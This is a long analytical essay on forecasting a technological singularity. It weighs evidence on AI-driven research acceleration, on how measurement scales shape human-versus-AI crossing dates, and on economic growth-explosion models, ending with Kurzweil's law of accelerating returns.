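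If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the remaining work, so the true figure may be higher. The estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

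Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

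In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

The sevenfold figure partly reflects how little losses had fallen before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering, neither of which the measure captures. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI tested the models on a small amount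 of text.

Even if the acceleration is real, the loss record doesn't show what caused it. Larger training runs, better data or a renewed effort by human researchers could all have contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration on several measures, at about the time labs introduced reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning. Those changes in method did not require AI to be improving itself. Progress did not speed up on another measure, which tests models in conditions that recent training had not focused on.

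Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This supports one premise of a software explosion, that better software can achieve a great deal without ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Labs may need less of it to train a given model but still need a great deal to discover how to do so, and the dispute about bottlenecks centers on this possibility.

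### Faster research is not yet a self-sustaining loop

AI can speed up research without starting an intelligence explosion. Better microscopes sped up biology, but people still had to design the next ones. If AI cuts the doubling time of software from six months to three, and the doubling time then stays at three, the growth rate doubles once and then stays constant.

Tom Cunningham and colleagues, whom Chan and colleagues quote, define self-sustaining acceleration more strictly: AI must be enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. Faster progress at a lab that is also hiring people and buying chips is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but are probably approaching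 it.

To estimate roughly how far away that level might be, suppose AI does a share s of research tasks, and each 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises total research effort by s per cent. The exponent in the growth equation is then 1 + sλ − β, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1/s. If AI does 26 per cent of the work, r must be above 3.8. If r is between 1.2 and 1.9, AI would have to do between 53 and 83 per cent of it. If the tasks left to people are strict bottlenecks, as Thorstad fears, no share short of 100 per cent would be enough.

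The share of research done by AI is rising fast, however, and a rising share speeds up progress by itself. Progress could therefore look like a self-sustaining loop for a while, even if r is below 1. Once AI does all the research, the share can't rise any further, and progress slows down again unless r is above 1 or the labs keep adding chips.

The most direct test would be for a lab to stop adding staff and chips for a year and see whether each improvement still came sooner than the last, but a lab racing its competitors is unlikely to agree to this. Chan and colleagues instead want companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. Outsiders could then estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much came from added staff and chips.

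## One scale of intelligence and one moment of crossing

Models of self-improvement track something fairly definite, such as the efficiency of AI software. Many accounts of the singularity track "intelligence" instead. In the usual picture, a rising line for machine intelligence crosses a level line for human intelligence, and the singularity comes at the crossing or soon after. This assumes that:

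- one scale can measure both people and machines;
- human intelligence stays at one fixed level on that scale;
- machines pass that level on one date, for everything that matters;
- it is clear what does the passing, whether one AI system or a whole society of them.

### The same progress on different scales

Ord uses chess to show how much depends on the scale. Suppose a program starts level with a certain grandmaster and gains 100 Elo points a year, so that its odds of winning rise tenfold every four years. Ignoring draws, its record against that grandmaster would be:

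| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same progress is linear in rating points, exponential in odds, and almost stops when measured by the chance of winning. But on all three scales the program overtakes the grandmaster in year 0. Changing the units can't change the date of a crossing, only how sudden it looks and how far ahead the winner seems. So we need agreed units to make sense of "AI will be a thousand times better than people", but not of "AI will pass people at chess in a given year".

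How large an advance in general AI capability looks depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, compares METR's time horizon with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index rises roughly in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially, but the two graphs look nearly the same when the time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 719. If minutes measured capability, this update would have added more than all previous AI research. Counted in doublings, it added 1.3, compared with about eight from one minute to 293.

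The essay suggests that the exponential growth in AI time horizons may come from how long tasks take people. If that time rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, steady gains in an AI's ability will make its time horizon grow exponentially. That seems plausible, but the growth would still matter, because employers pay for labour by the hour.

### Infinities that come from the units

A finite-time singularity remains under some changes of scale. For example, if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. But some natural measures of the same ability are not similar, so one can become infinite while nothing remarkable happens to the other.

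A coordinate singularity is an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole has one at the event horizon, though physicists took decades to establish this. The description also has an infinity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

Ord's example for AI is the mean time between failures, a standard measure in engineering. Suppose an AI gets 90 per cent of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a month. It fails once every 10 tasks at the start, once every 20 after five months and once every 100 after nine. After ten months, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, but only because accuracy has reached 100 per cent. The curve is 100/(10 − t), which is the hyperbola from the earlier table multiplied by ten. Many real systems never reach perfect accuracy, though it is possible.

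METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. According to Ord, an infinite time horizon would mean that an AI could do the kinds of task METR tests at any length with perfect reliability. It would not show that the AI could keep learning on the job, learn from few examples or think creatively. Other systems might still solve much harder problems with much less computing power. An infinite time horizon also wouldn't make the AI infinitely fast, so it gives no reason to expect the generation time of self-improvement to shrink towards zero.

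Strictly, an AI has an infinite 50 per cent time horizon if it succeeds at least half the time on tasks of every length, which is still very demanding. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a LessWrong post, points out that an AI with any lasting chance of an unrecoverable error will fail at tasks that are long enough. If that chance is only 0.1 per cent an hour, the success rate falls to 50 per cent at about 693 hours.

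A finite time horizon is also easy to misread as the task length at which a model matches people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So there was no single such length, even within one set of mostly software tasks.

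### How steady progress can look like a jump

The linear takeover Sandberg describes involves no acceleration but could still look sudden. Observers barely notice differences between machines that are far less intelligent than people, but they are very sensitive to differences near the human level. In Sandberg's model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, machine intelligence after t years is a + bt, where a is the starting level and b is the yearly gain, while apparent intelligence grows as e^(a+bt).

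Suppose people range from 95 to 105 on some scale, and AI starts at 0 and gains 5 points a year. It spends 19 years below everyone and then passes the whole human range in two. Someone who judges AI only by whether it matches people will see 19 years of failure and then a sudden leap. Sandberg quotes Vinge as answering "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as people. Because steady progress can look like a sudden leap past people, such a leap is not by itself evidence of an intelligence explosion.

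The model relies on the human range being narrow, but on some scales it is wide. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, includes human scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Skilled people without the relevant training got 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Experts in the field got 81 per cent, so an AI that moves from the first level to the second has crossed most of the scale.

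Even so, AI quickly passed human experts on the GPQA test. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that when researchers built the full test in late 2023, experts scored 65 per cent and the best model 39 per cent. Leading models passed the experts within about a year. The scores also record progress below the human level, so the jump on this test didn't just seem sudden because people had overlooked earlier progress.

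Steady progress can also have sudden effects. Sandberg describes an economic model by Hanson in which technical progress never speeds up and the price of machines able to replace people falls steadily. Employers buy almost none while the machines cost more than human workers, then switch to them within a few years once the machines cost less.

### Many crossings

The Policy Lab's index uses four scales instead of one because no single scale could rank people and AI models correctly on every test. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. The table gives the lab's main estimates for three of the four scales, from the end of August 2026.

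| Ability | Human level | When leading models reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Every level tested | Already passed, from 2023 |
| Long practical computer tasks | Skilled generalists | About August 2026 |
| Long practical computer tasks | Committees of experts | Mid-2027 (projected) |
| Abstract puzzles | Average people | Probably passed |
| Abstract puzzles | Experts | Spring 2027 (projected) |
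| Abstract puzzles | Top performers | Mid-2028 (projected) |

These dates are rough. The lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, and had to add assumptions about which people and models should do better. Four of its ten runs produced a different solution, in which leading models were still below average people on abstract puzzles but would soon pass every human level on practical tasks. In both solutions, AI passes people at different times on different abilities.

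The gaps can be very large. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, the best model scored 81 per cent and experts 43 per cent, though the lab acknowledges that this is better evidence of broad recall than of scientific skill. Robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index, which Margondai and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56 per cent when asked to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long.

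Models sometimes fail in ways that are odd given their strengths. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model that kept proposing invalid chess endgame positions, although it could write excellent code and had already loaded a chess library that could have checked them. The paper attributes this to a weak ability to monitor its own thinking, or metacognition, and accepts that a later model may well fix this case. Weaknesses of this kind have often disappeared quickly. Leading models scored under 5 per cent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in 2025, and the lab now thinks models have probably passed average people on puzzles like these.

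The human level isn't fixed either, since it depends on which people take part, what they may use and how long they have. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Microsoft-affiliated researchers in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80 per cent of 304 difficult medical cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. The doctors were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. In research-engineering tests from the 2025 AI Index, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. AI has improved a great deal since, but on those tests it passed people at short tasks before long ones.

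### The case that abilities rise together

Uneven scores would matter less if one underlying ability determined most of them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that AI's capabilities are increasingly improving together. There is also strong statistical evidence for a general factor, a single number for each model that accounts for much of the variation in its scores across different tests.

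The best large-sample evidence comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which analysed 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. One factor, closely related to every benchmark, accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, compared with typically 40 to 60 per cent in tests of people. Epoch AI found that benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, typically rank models almost as similarly (median correlation 0.68) as benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

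Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost any test, so a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, as Epoch AI warns. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reduced this problem by analysing models from separate periods. The main factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among models released after labs introduced reasoning models in September 2024. That could mean models are becoming more specialised, but the later figure comes from just four models.

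Earlier studies disagreed even on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study that found three factors and another that found a general factor explaining 65.6 per cent of the variation. The choice of models and tests affects the result.

A general factor can have more than one cause. New phones tend to have both better cameras and better batteries, but improving the camera does nothing for the battery. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one ability underlies all the scores, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities. It finds slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic's Claude models were unusually good at acting as agents but not at advanced mathematics, which suggests that work on one ability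 did not automatically improve the other. Abilities that still lag should catch up without special effort if the deep explanation is right, but developers will have to work on each one if the contingent explanation is right.

Neither explanation implies a single crossing date. Suppose every model gets the same score on test A as on test B, so that one factor explains all the differences between models. If people average 30 on A and 90 on B, improving models will still pass people on A long before they do on B. The general factor describes how AI models differ from one another, but the crossing dates also depend on how models differ from people.

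### Fast or slow, local or global

Even a well-defined crossing could happen in different ways. Sandberg distinguishes local transitions, in which one system or small group pulls ahead, from global ones, in which the whole economy changes. Either could be fast or slow. One lab could leave every rival behind within weeks, or many companies could deploy similar systems over several decades. People could call either one "the singularity", but the first could concentrate power before governments had time to respond, while the second would give them years.

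Faster progress makes a local transition more likely. Suppose the leading lab is four months ahead of its rival and capability, on some measure, doubles every four months. The leader's best system is then twice as capable as the rival's. If both labs start progressing ten times as fast and the lead remains four months, the leader will be ten doublings ahead, and its system will be 1,024 times as capable. Ord thinks such wider gaps would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Rivals could prevent that outcome by copying the leader's methods quickly enough to shorten the lead.

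It may also be unclear what has crossed the threshold. Hutter imagines a society of human-like minds running on computers that keep getting faster. If everything in their world speeds up equally, they notice no change. People outside see them think faster and faster until nobody can follow, and may no longer recognise their activity as intelligent. Such a society could do far more intellectual work than ours even if none of its minds were cleverer than a person.

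Anyone who makes a claim about "the moment" therefore has to specify the task, the people in the comparison, and the time and tools those people get. They also have to specify whether they mean one system, a group of systems or AI in general use, and how reliable the AI must be. The required reliability alone can change the date considerably. If an AI is equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, the tasks it completes 99 per cent of the time are only about one sixty-ninth as long as those it completes half the time. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would need another 22 months to complete those longer tasks 99 per cent of the time. The choice of task and people matters even more. On the Policy Lab's main estimates, the date when AI passes people could be 2023, August 2026 or mid-2028, depending on that choice.

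## From faster AI research to a transformed economy

AI could surpass people at every kind of research and still take decades to change how most people live. Good's 1965 argument is only about machine intelligence and has no premise about farms, factories or hospitals.

Kurzweil's definition of the singularity includes a transformed economy. In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) described a world in which people can make almost any physical product on demand, illness is gone, and nobody is hungry or poor. The arrival of such a world, Kurzweil wrote, "is, in essence, the Singularity". A forecast of the singularity in this sense is also a forecast about construction, medicine and manufacturing, and evidence about the pace of AI research supports only the first step of that forecast.

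### Two kinds of growth explosion

Economists have tried to say exactly what a singularity in the economy would be. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, define two kinds of growth explosion:

- Type I: growth rates rise without limit, but output is finite at every date.
- Type II: output becomes infinite by some fixed date.

They noticed that writers who name a date for the singularity may mean when a Type I explosion starts or when a Type II explosion reaches infinity. They thought Kurzweil expected Type I, which fits his double-exponential curve. They classified Vinge as expecting Type II, although he said that nothing in his version becomes infinite.

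Neither type has to be fast. In their simplest Type I case, machines do all the work of producing goods, so output depends only on how much capital there is (machines, buildings and computers) and how productive it is. The growth rate of output is then

growth = g + sA − δ

Here A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people reinvest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose A is 0.3 and rises by 1 per cent a year, people reinvest a quarter of output, and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. At first, output grows by 1 + 7.5 − 5 = 3.5 per cent a year. After 70 years A has doubled and output grows by 11 per cent a year. Growth takes about 150 years to reach 30 per cent. This meets the definition of an explosion, but growth would rise too slowly for anyone to notice within a decade.

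A Type II explosion can follow if machines also do all the research, because new ideas then lead to more capital, which in turn produces more ideas. As in the returns-to-research model, whether this happens depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Aghion and colleagues remark that AI might overcome the limits of human researchers without changing what ideas there are to discover.

A plain threshold is more useful for forecasting than either type. Davidson calls growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 35 years at 2 per cent.

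### How one slow task limits the total

The main argument against explosive growth is that an economy needs many different things, and AI may speed up only some of them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce thing limits total output even when everything else is plentiful, whereas above 1 a plentiful thing can largely replace the scarce one.

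Suppose an economy depends on five equally important tasks. AI multiplies the output of four of them by x, while the fifth, perhaps some kind of hands-on work, stays where it was. If the elasticity is 0.5, total output compared with the start is

Y = 1/(0.8/x + 0.2)

The table compares this with two higher elasticities.

| Output of the four fast tasks | Total, elasticity 0.5 | Total, elasticity 1 | Total, elasticity 2 |
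|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.77 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 40 | 67 |
| 1,000 times | 4.98 | 251 | 650 |
| No limit | 5 | no limit | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, total output can never pass five times its starting level, however productive the four tasks become. Raising their productivity from 100 to 1,000 times its starting level adds less than 4 per cent to total output. But when AI has only doubled the output of the four tasks, the three totals are within about 6 per cent of one another, so early data are little help in telling which column describes the economy.

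Some evidence supports the first column. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Alwyn Young of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Aghion and colleagues similarly compare computers, which calculate about 10¹¹ times as fast as at the end of the Second World War, with power stations, which have become only modestly more efficient, partly because thermodynamics limits them.

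The example overstates the bottleneck because it assumes workers stay in their original tasks. If everyone from the four automated tasks moved to the fifth and worked as well there as the people already doing it, the limit would rise from 5 to 25. That would take time, since an accountant who lost their job would have to retrain to become an electrician.

The limit also applies to the level of output, not to how fast the economy reaches it, so bottlenecks can rule out unlimited growth more easily than they can rule out a decade of very fast growth. If AI made the four tasks 100 times as productive within ten years, output would rise 4.8-fold, or about 17 per cent a year, even with the fifth task unchanged.

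Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much bottlenecks would slow things down. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in productivity from then to 2023. (Productivity here means output relative to labour and capital together.) They then project automation forwards in two ways:

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075.
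- If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060.

Those results are from a March 2026 draft in which Jones and Tonetti warned that their numbers might change. The results also rest on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that an earlier version had output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. The gap between the two projections is still informative. Both include bottlenecks, and the explosion happens in the second because machines eventually take over the last slow tasks.

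The dispute therefore depends largely on whether better AI would speed up physical work. Aghion and colleagues separate cognitive tasks from physical ones and assume that intelligence explodes in the cognitive tasks. Even after an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory, the direct effect on output could be modest if physical tasks are essential and AI does nothing to improve them. But if a superintelligence could invent much better robots, materials and ways of building, physical productivity would explode too.

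### Nordhaus's tests and newer data

Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015, published in a journal in 2021) defines the singularity as a boundary that information technology crosses, after which economic growth rises sharply. The key question for him was how far information can substitute for ordinary inputs, which determines which column of the table applies. He modeled such an economy, worked out what should happen as it approached the boundary, and checked mostly US data for each sign. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* counts six such tests.

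| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It was slowing down |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | It was rising by about half a percentage point a year |
| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices were falling slowly, except for computers |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It was shrinking slightly relative to output |
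| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but dominance was over a century away |
| Wage growth speeds up | It was slowing down |

Four of the six tests failed. The other two, on capital's share of income and on information technology, showed trends toward a singularity, but so slow that reaching it would take about a century. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

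Those data are about ten years old and predate today's AI. Newer US figures bear on three of the tests. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, output per hour in businesses outside farming has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019. The slowdown is over, but growth has only returned to about its average since 1947, 2.2 per cent a year.

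Workers' share of output was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus's second test requires this share to fall. But the remaining 47.3 per cent includes more than the returns to machines, and it would take another 105 years to reach 100 per cent if it rose by half a point a year. Wages fail the test more clearly, since hourly pay after inflation rose by only 0.7 per cent over the year, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent.

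Repeating the tests today would therefore give much the same answer, but they are less reassuring than they look. The date of 2100 comes from extending slow trends in a straight line, which can only produce a late date, just as fitting a hyperbola can only produce an early one. In Jones and Tonetti's faster projection, the explosion comes only once the last bottlenecks are gone, so national statistics might give little warning.

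### Hanson's growth modes

Economic history further back than Nordhaus looked shows sudden changes in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted estimates of world output over about two million years with three periods of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and each new period's growth rate was roughly a hundred times the previous one's.

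If a fourth period continued the pattern, output would double in weeks or months. World output took about 20 years to double between 1975 and 1995, according to the estimates in *Hyperbolic growth*. At a hundredth of that time, output would double every 73 days and grow 32-fold in a year. Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days might arrive within a century.

The pattern is weak evidence because three periods contain only two changes of pace, and the estimates for the earliest period are very uncertain. It also doesn't explain what would cause the next change after industry, so anyone who cites it in support of an AI singularity has to argue separately that AI will be the cause.

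In Hanson's fourth period, the growth rate would jump once and then stay constant, so the period would not be a growth explosion of either type that Aghion and colleagues define. It would still transform the world within months, while the Type I explosion worked out above would take generations.

The long acceleration in economic growth stopped in the 1970s. In the *Hyperbolic growth* series, the time for world output to double fell from 1,000 years to 15 by 1975, then lengthened to 20 years or more. Davidson attributes this to a broken feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors.

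### The dispute in 2026

AI could close that loop again, because an economy can turn output into AI workers much faster than into children. This is why many standard growth models produce explosive growth once machines can do most or all work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) finds that this is often the default result. *On not feeling the AGI* notes that Epoch AI's model can produce growth of about 30 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti list recent work by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among the models in which automating both production and research can make growth explode.

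The economists Moll and Imas (September 2026) make the fullest recent case against a near-term explosion in economic growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They accept that AI capabilities are already exploding and that a textbook model with innocent-looking parameter values can turn this into explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10 per cent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline.

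Moll and Imas were responding to much higher growth forecasts from people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 per cent a year. The phrase could also mean two doublings in the decade, or about 15 per cent a year.

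Moll and Imas suggest considering how much richer people will be before considering growth rates. Growth of only 4.7 per cent a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, which may sound dramatic. Growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This approach helps catch careless forecasts, though it can't show that a tenfold rise is impossible.

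They argue that double-digit growth needs five things to hold together:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting towards work that machines can't do or things that are physically scarce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
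5. Technology itself improves explosively because AI does the research.

The fifth condition looks stronger than necessary. By their own account, replacing workers with machines removes labour as a bottleneck, which could produce a burst of very fast growth without an explosion in research. The first two conditions are harder to dismiss. Together they require that, within about a decade, no important slow task remains in an economy full of messy jobs, building permits and customers who prefer to deal with people.

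The third condition concerns demand, which most growth models leave out. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* examines who would buy the output if machines did most jobs and wages collapsed. Workers spend most of what they earn, while owners of capital save more. If firms expected weak sales, they might stop investing, and the economy could shrink. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, also find that AI could cause such a slump, but in their model a central bank can turn it into a boom by loosening monetary policy. Owners could also spend their income on more data centres and robots, as they do in the explosive models. Weak demand therefore seems more likely to interrupt fast growth than to prevent it permanently.

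The Australian economist John Quiggin joined the argument in October with Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*. The reply consists largely of a review of Kurzweil that he had written 21 years earlier. Its central question is what happens to spending on computing as computing gets cheaper, which depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose the price halves ten times:

| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought | Spending on computing |
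|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 1/32 of the starting level |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32,768 times as much | 32 times the starting level |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free but adds almost nothing to growth, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If it is above 1, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, which then grows at roughly computing's own pace. *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) gave the example of communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990, once the sector became digital. Quiggin called steady growth a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the familiar rate of about 3 per cent.

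Quiggin's later post, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), applied this to AI. He found it "a bit more plausible" that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged, but added that nobody can tell for sure. But past elasticities reflect demand for computers that could not do most jobs. Quiggin allows that if AI systems could replace workers in most occupations, people might want far more computing at a given price than they ever have.

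Anthropic's growth scenarios cover most of the range in dispute. *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), by the economist Diane Coyle and published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, lists them as 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 per cent a year, with 12 per cent unemployment in the highest. Coyle objects that such studies estimate how much more AI will let people produce but hardly ever address what the extra production will be for.

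Measured growth is still close to the bottom of that range. In the third quarter of 2026, US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent and output per hour at 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020 (Mutikani, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, Reuters, 2026). But single quarters are unreliable. The first estimate of that productivity figure, a month earlier, was 3.6 per cent, and growth over the whole year was 2.4 per cent.

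These figures fit Moll and Imas's view well, but they are only weak evidence against an explosion later, because models of explosive growth require machines that can do most work, and in 2026 machines can't. The figures do count against the idea that faster AI research shows up quickly in the economy, since output per hour has shown nothing like the twofold speed-up that METR estimates at Anthropic.

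Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year up to and including 2033. The bet is a better test than the argument around it, but they could win it even if their main claim is wrong. Growth of 12 per cent in 2032, for example, would refute the claim without losing them the bet.

### Four speeds to forecast separately

A forecaster who expects "the singularity" to transform the economy makes claims about at least four rates of change. One person could consistently expect AI research to go ten times as fast by 2029, output to grow by 5 per cent a year in the 2030s, and house-building to go on much as it does now.

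The speed of research is how quickly AI capabilities improve compared with a stated earlier period. Chan and colleagues warn that capabilities could grow too fast for society to keep up, so slow economic change would not prove safety, since it might just mean that the gap between capabilities and society's ability to keep up is widening.

The speed of adoption is how soon organisations hand a given share of their work to AI. It depends on cost, reliability, laws, habits and how long firms take to reorganise. A forecast should name the industry or country, because a software company may change within months while a hospital may take longer.

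A forecast of output growth needs a measure, a rate and a period, such as "world output grows by more than 30 per cent in some year before 2040". Output growth can also miss what people care about. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that even full automation could raise or lower measured growth, partly because statisticians have no simple way to compare an economy with one that makes entirely new goods. Forecasters who are interested in health or living standards should forecast those directly.

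Physical production is how fast people and machines can make things such as houses, power stations and robots. Kurzweil's products on demand fall into this category, which has the weakest recent record. Output per hour in US manufacturing fell by 0.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019.

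## Inevitability, salvation and doom

Forecasts of research speed or economic growth usually include a margin of error. People who discuss "the singularity" often also assume, without allowing for uncertainty, that it is bound to happen and that we already know whether it will be good or bad. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known argument that it is inevitable, and in his writing he often takes for granted that we know how it will turn out.

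### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The argument has three main steps:

1. Each stage of evolution uses the methods of the last stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially.
2. As a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth also rises.
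3. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential. A new method then takes over, and exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil supports this with milestones that arrive ever faster. The first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, and Homo sapiens took only hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by 2001 a comparable change took only a few. Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. (That figure seems to count each decade at the rate it ends with. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years.)

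*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as a trend that supposedly proves the singularity "is not just likely but inevitable". The inevitability comes from the third step, in which a new method always replaces the exhausted one. The first two steps alone describe growth that could stop when a method runs out.

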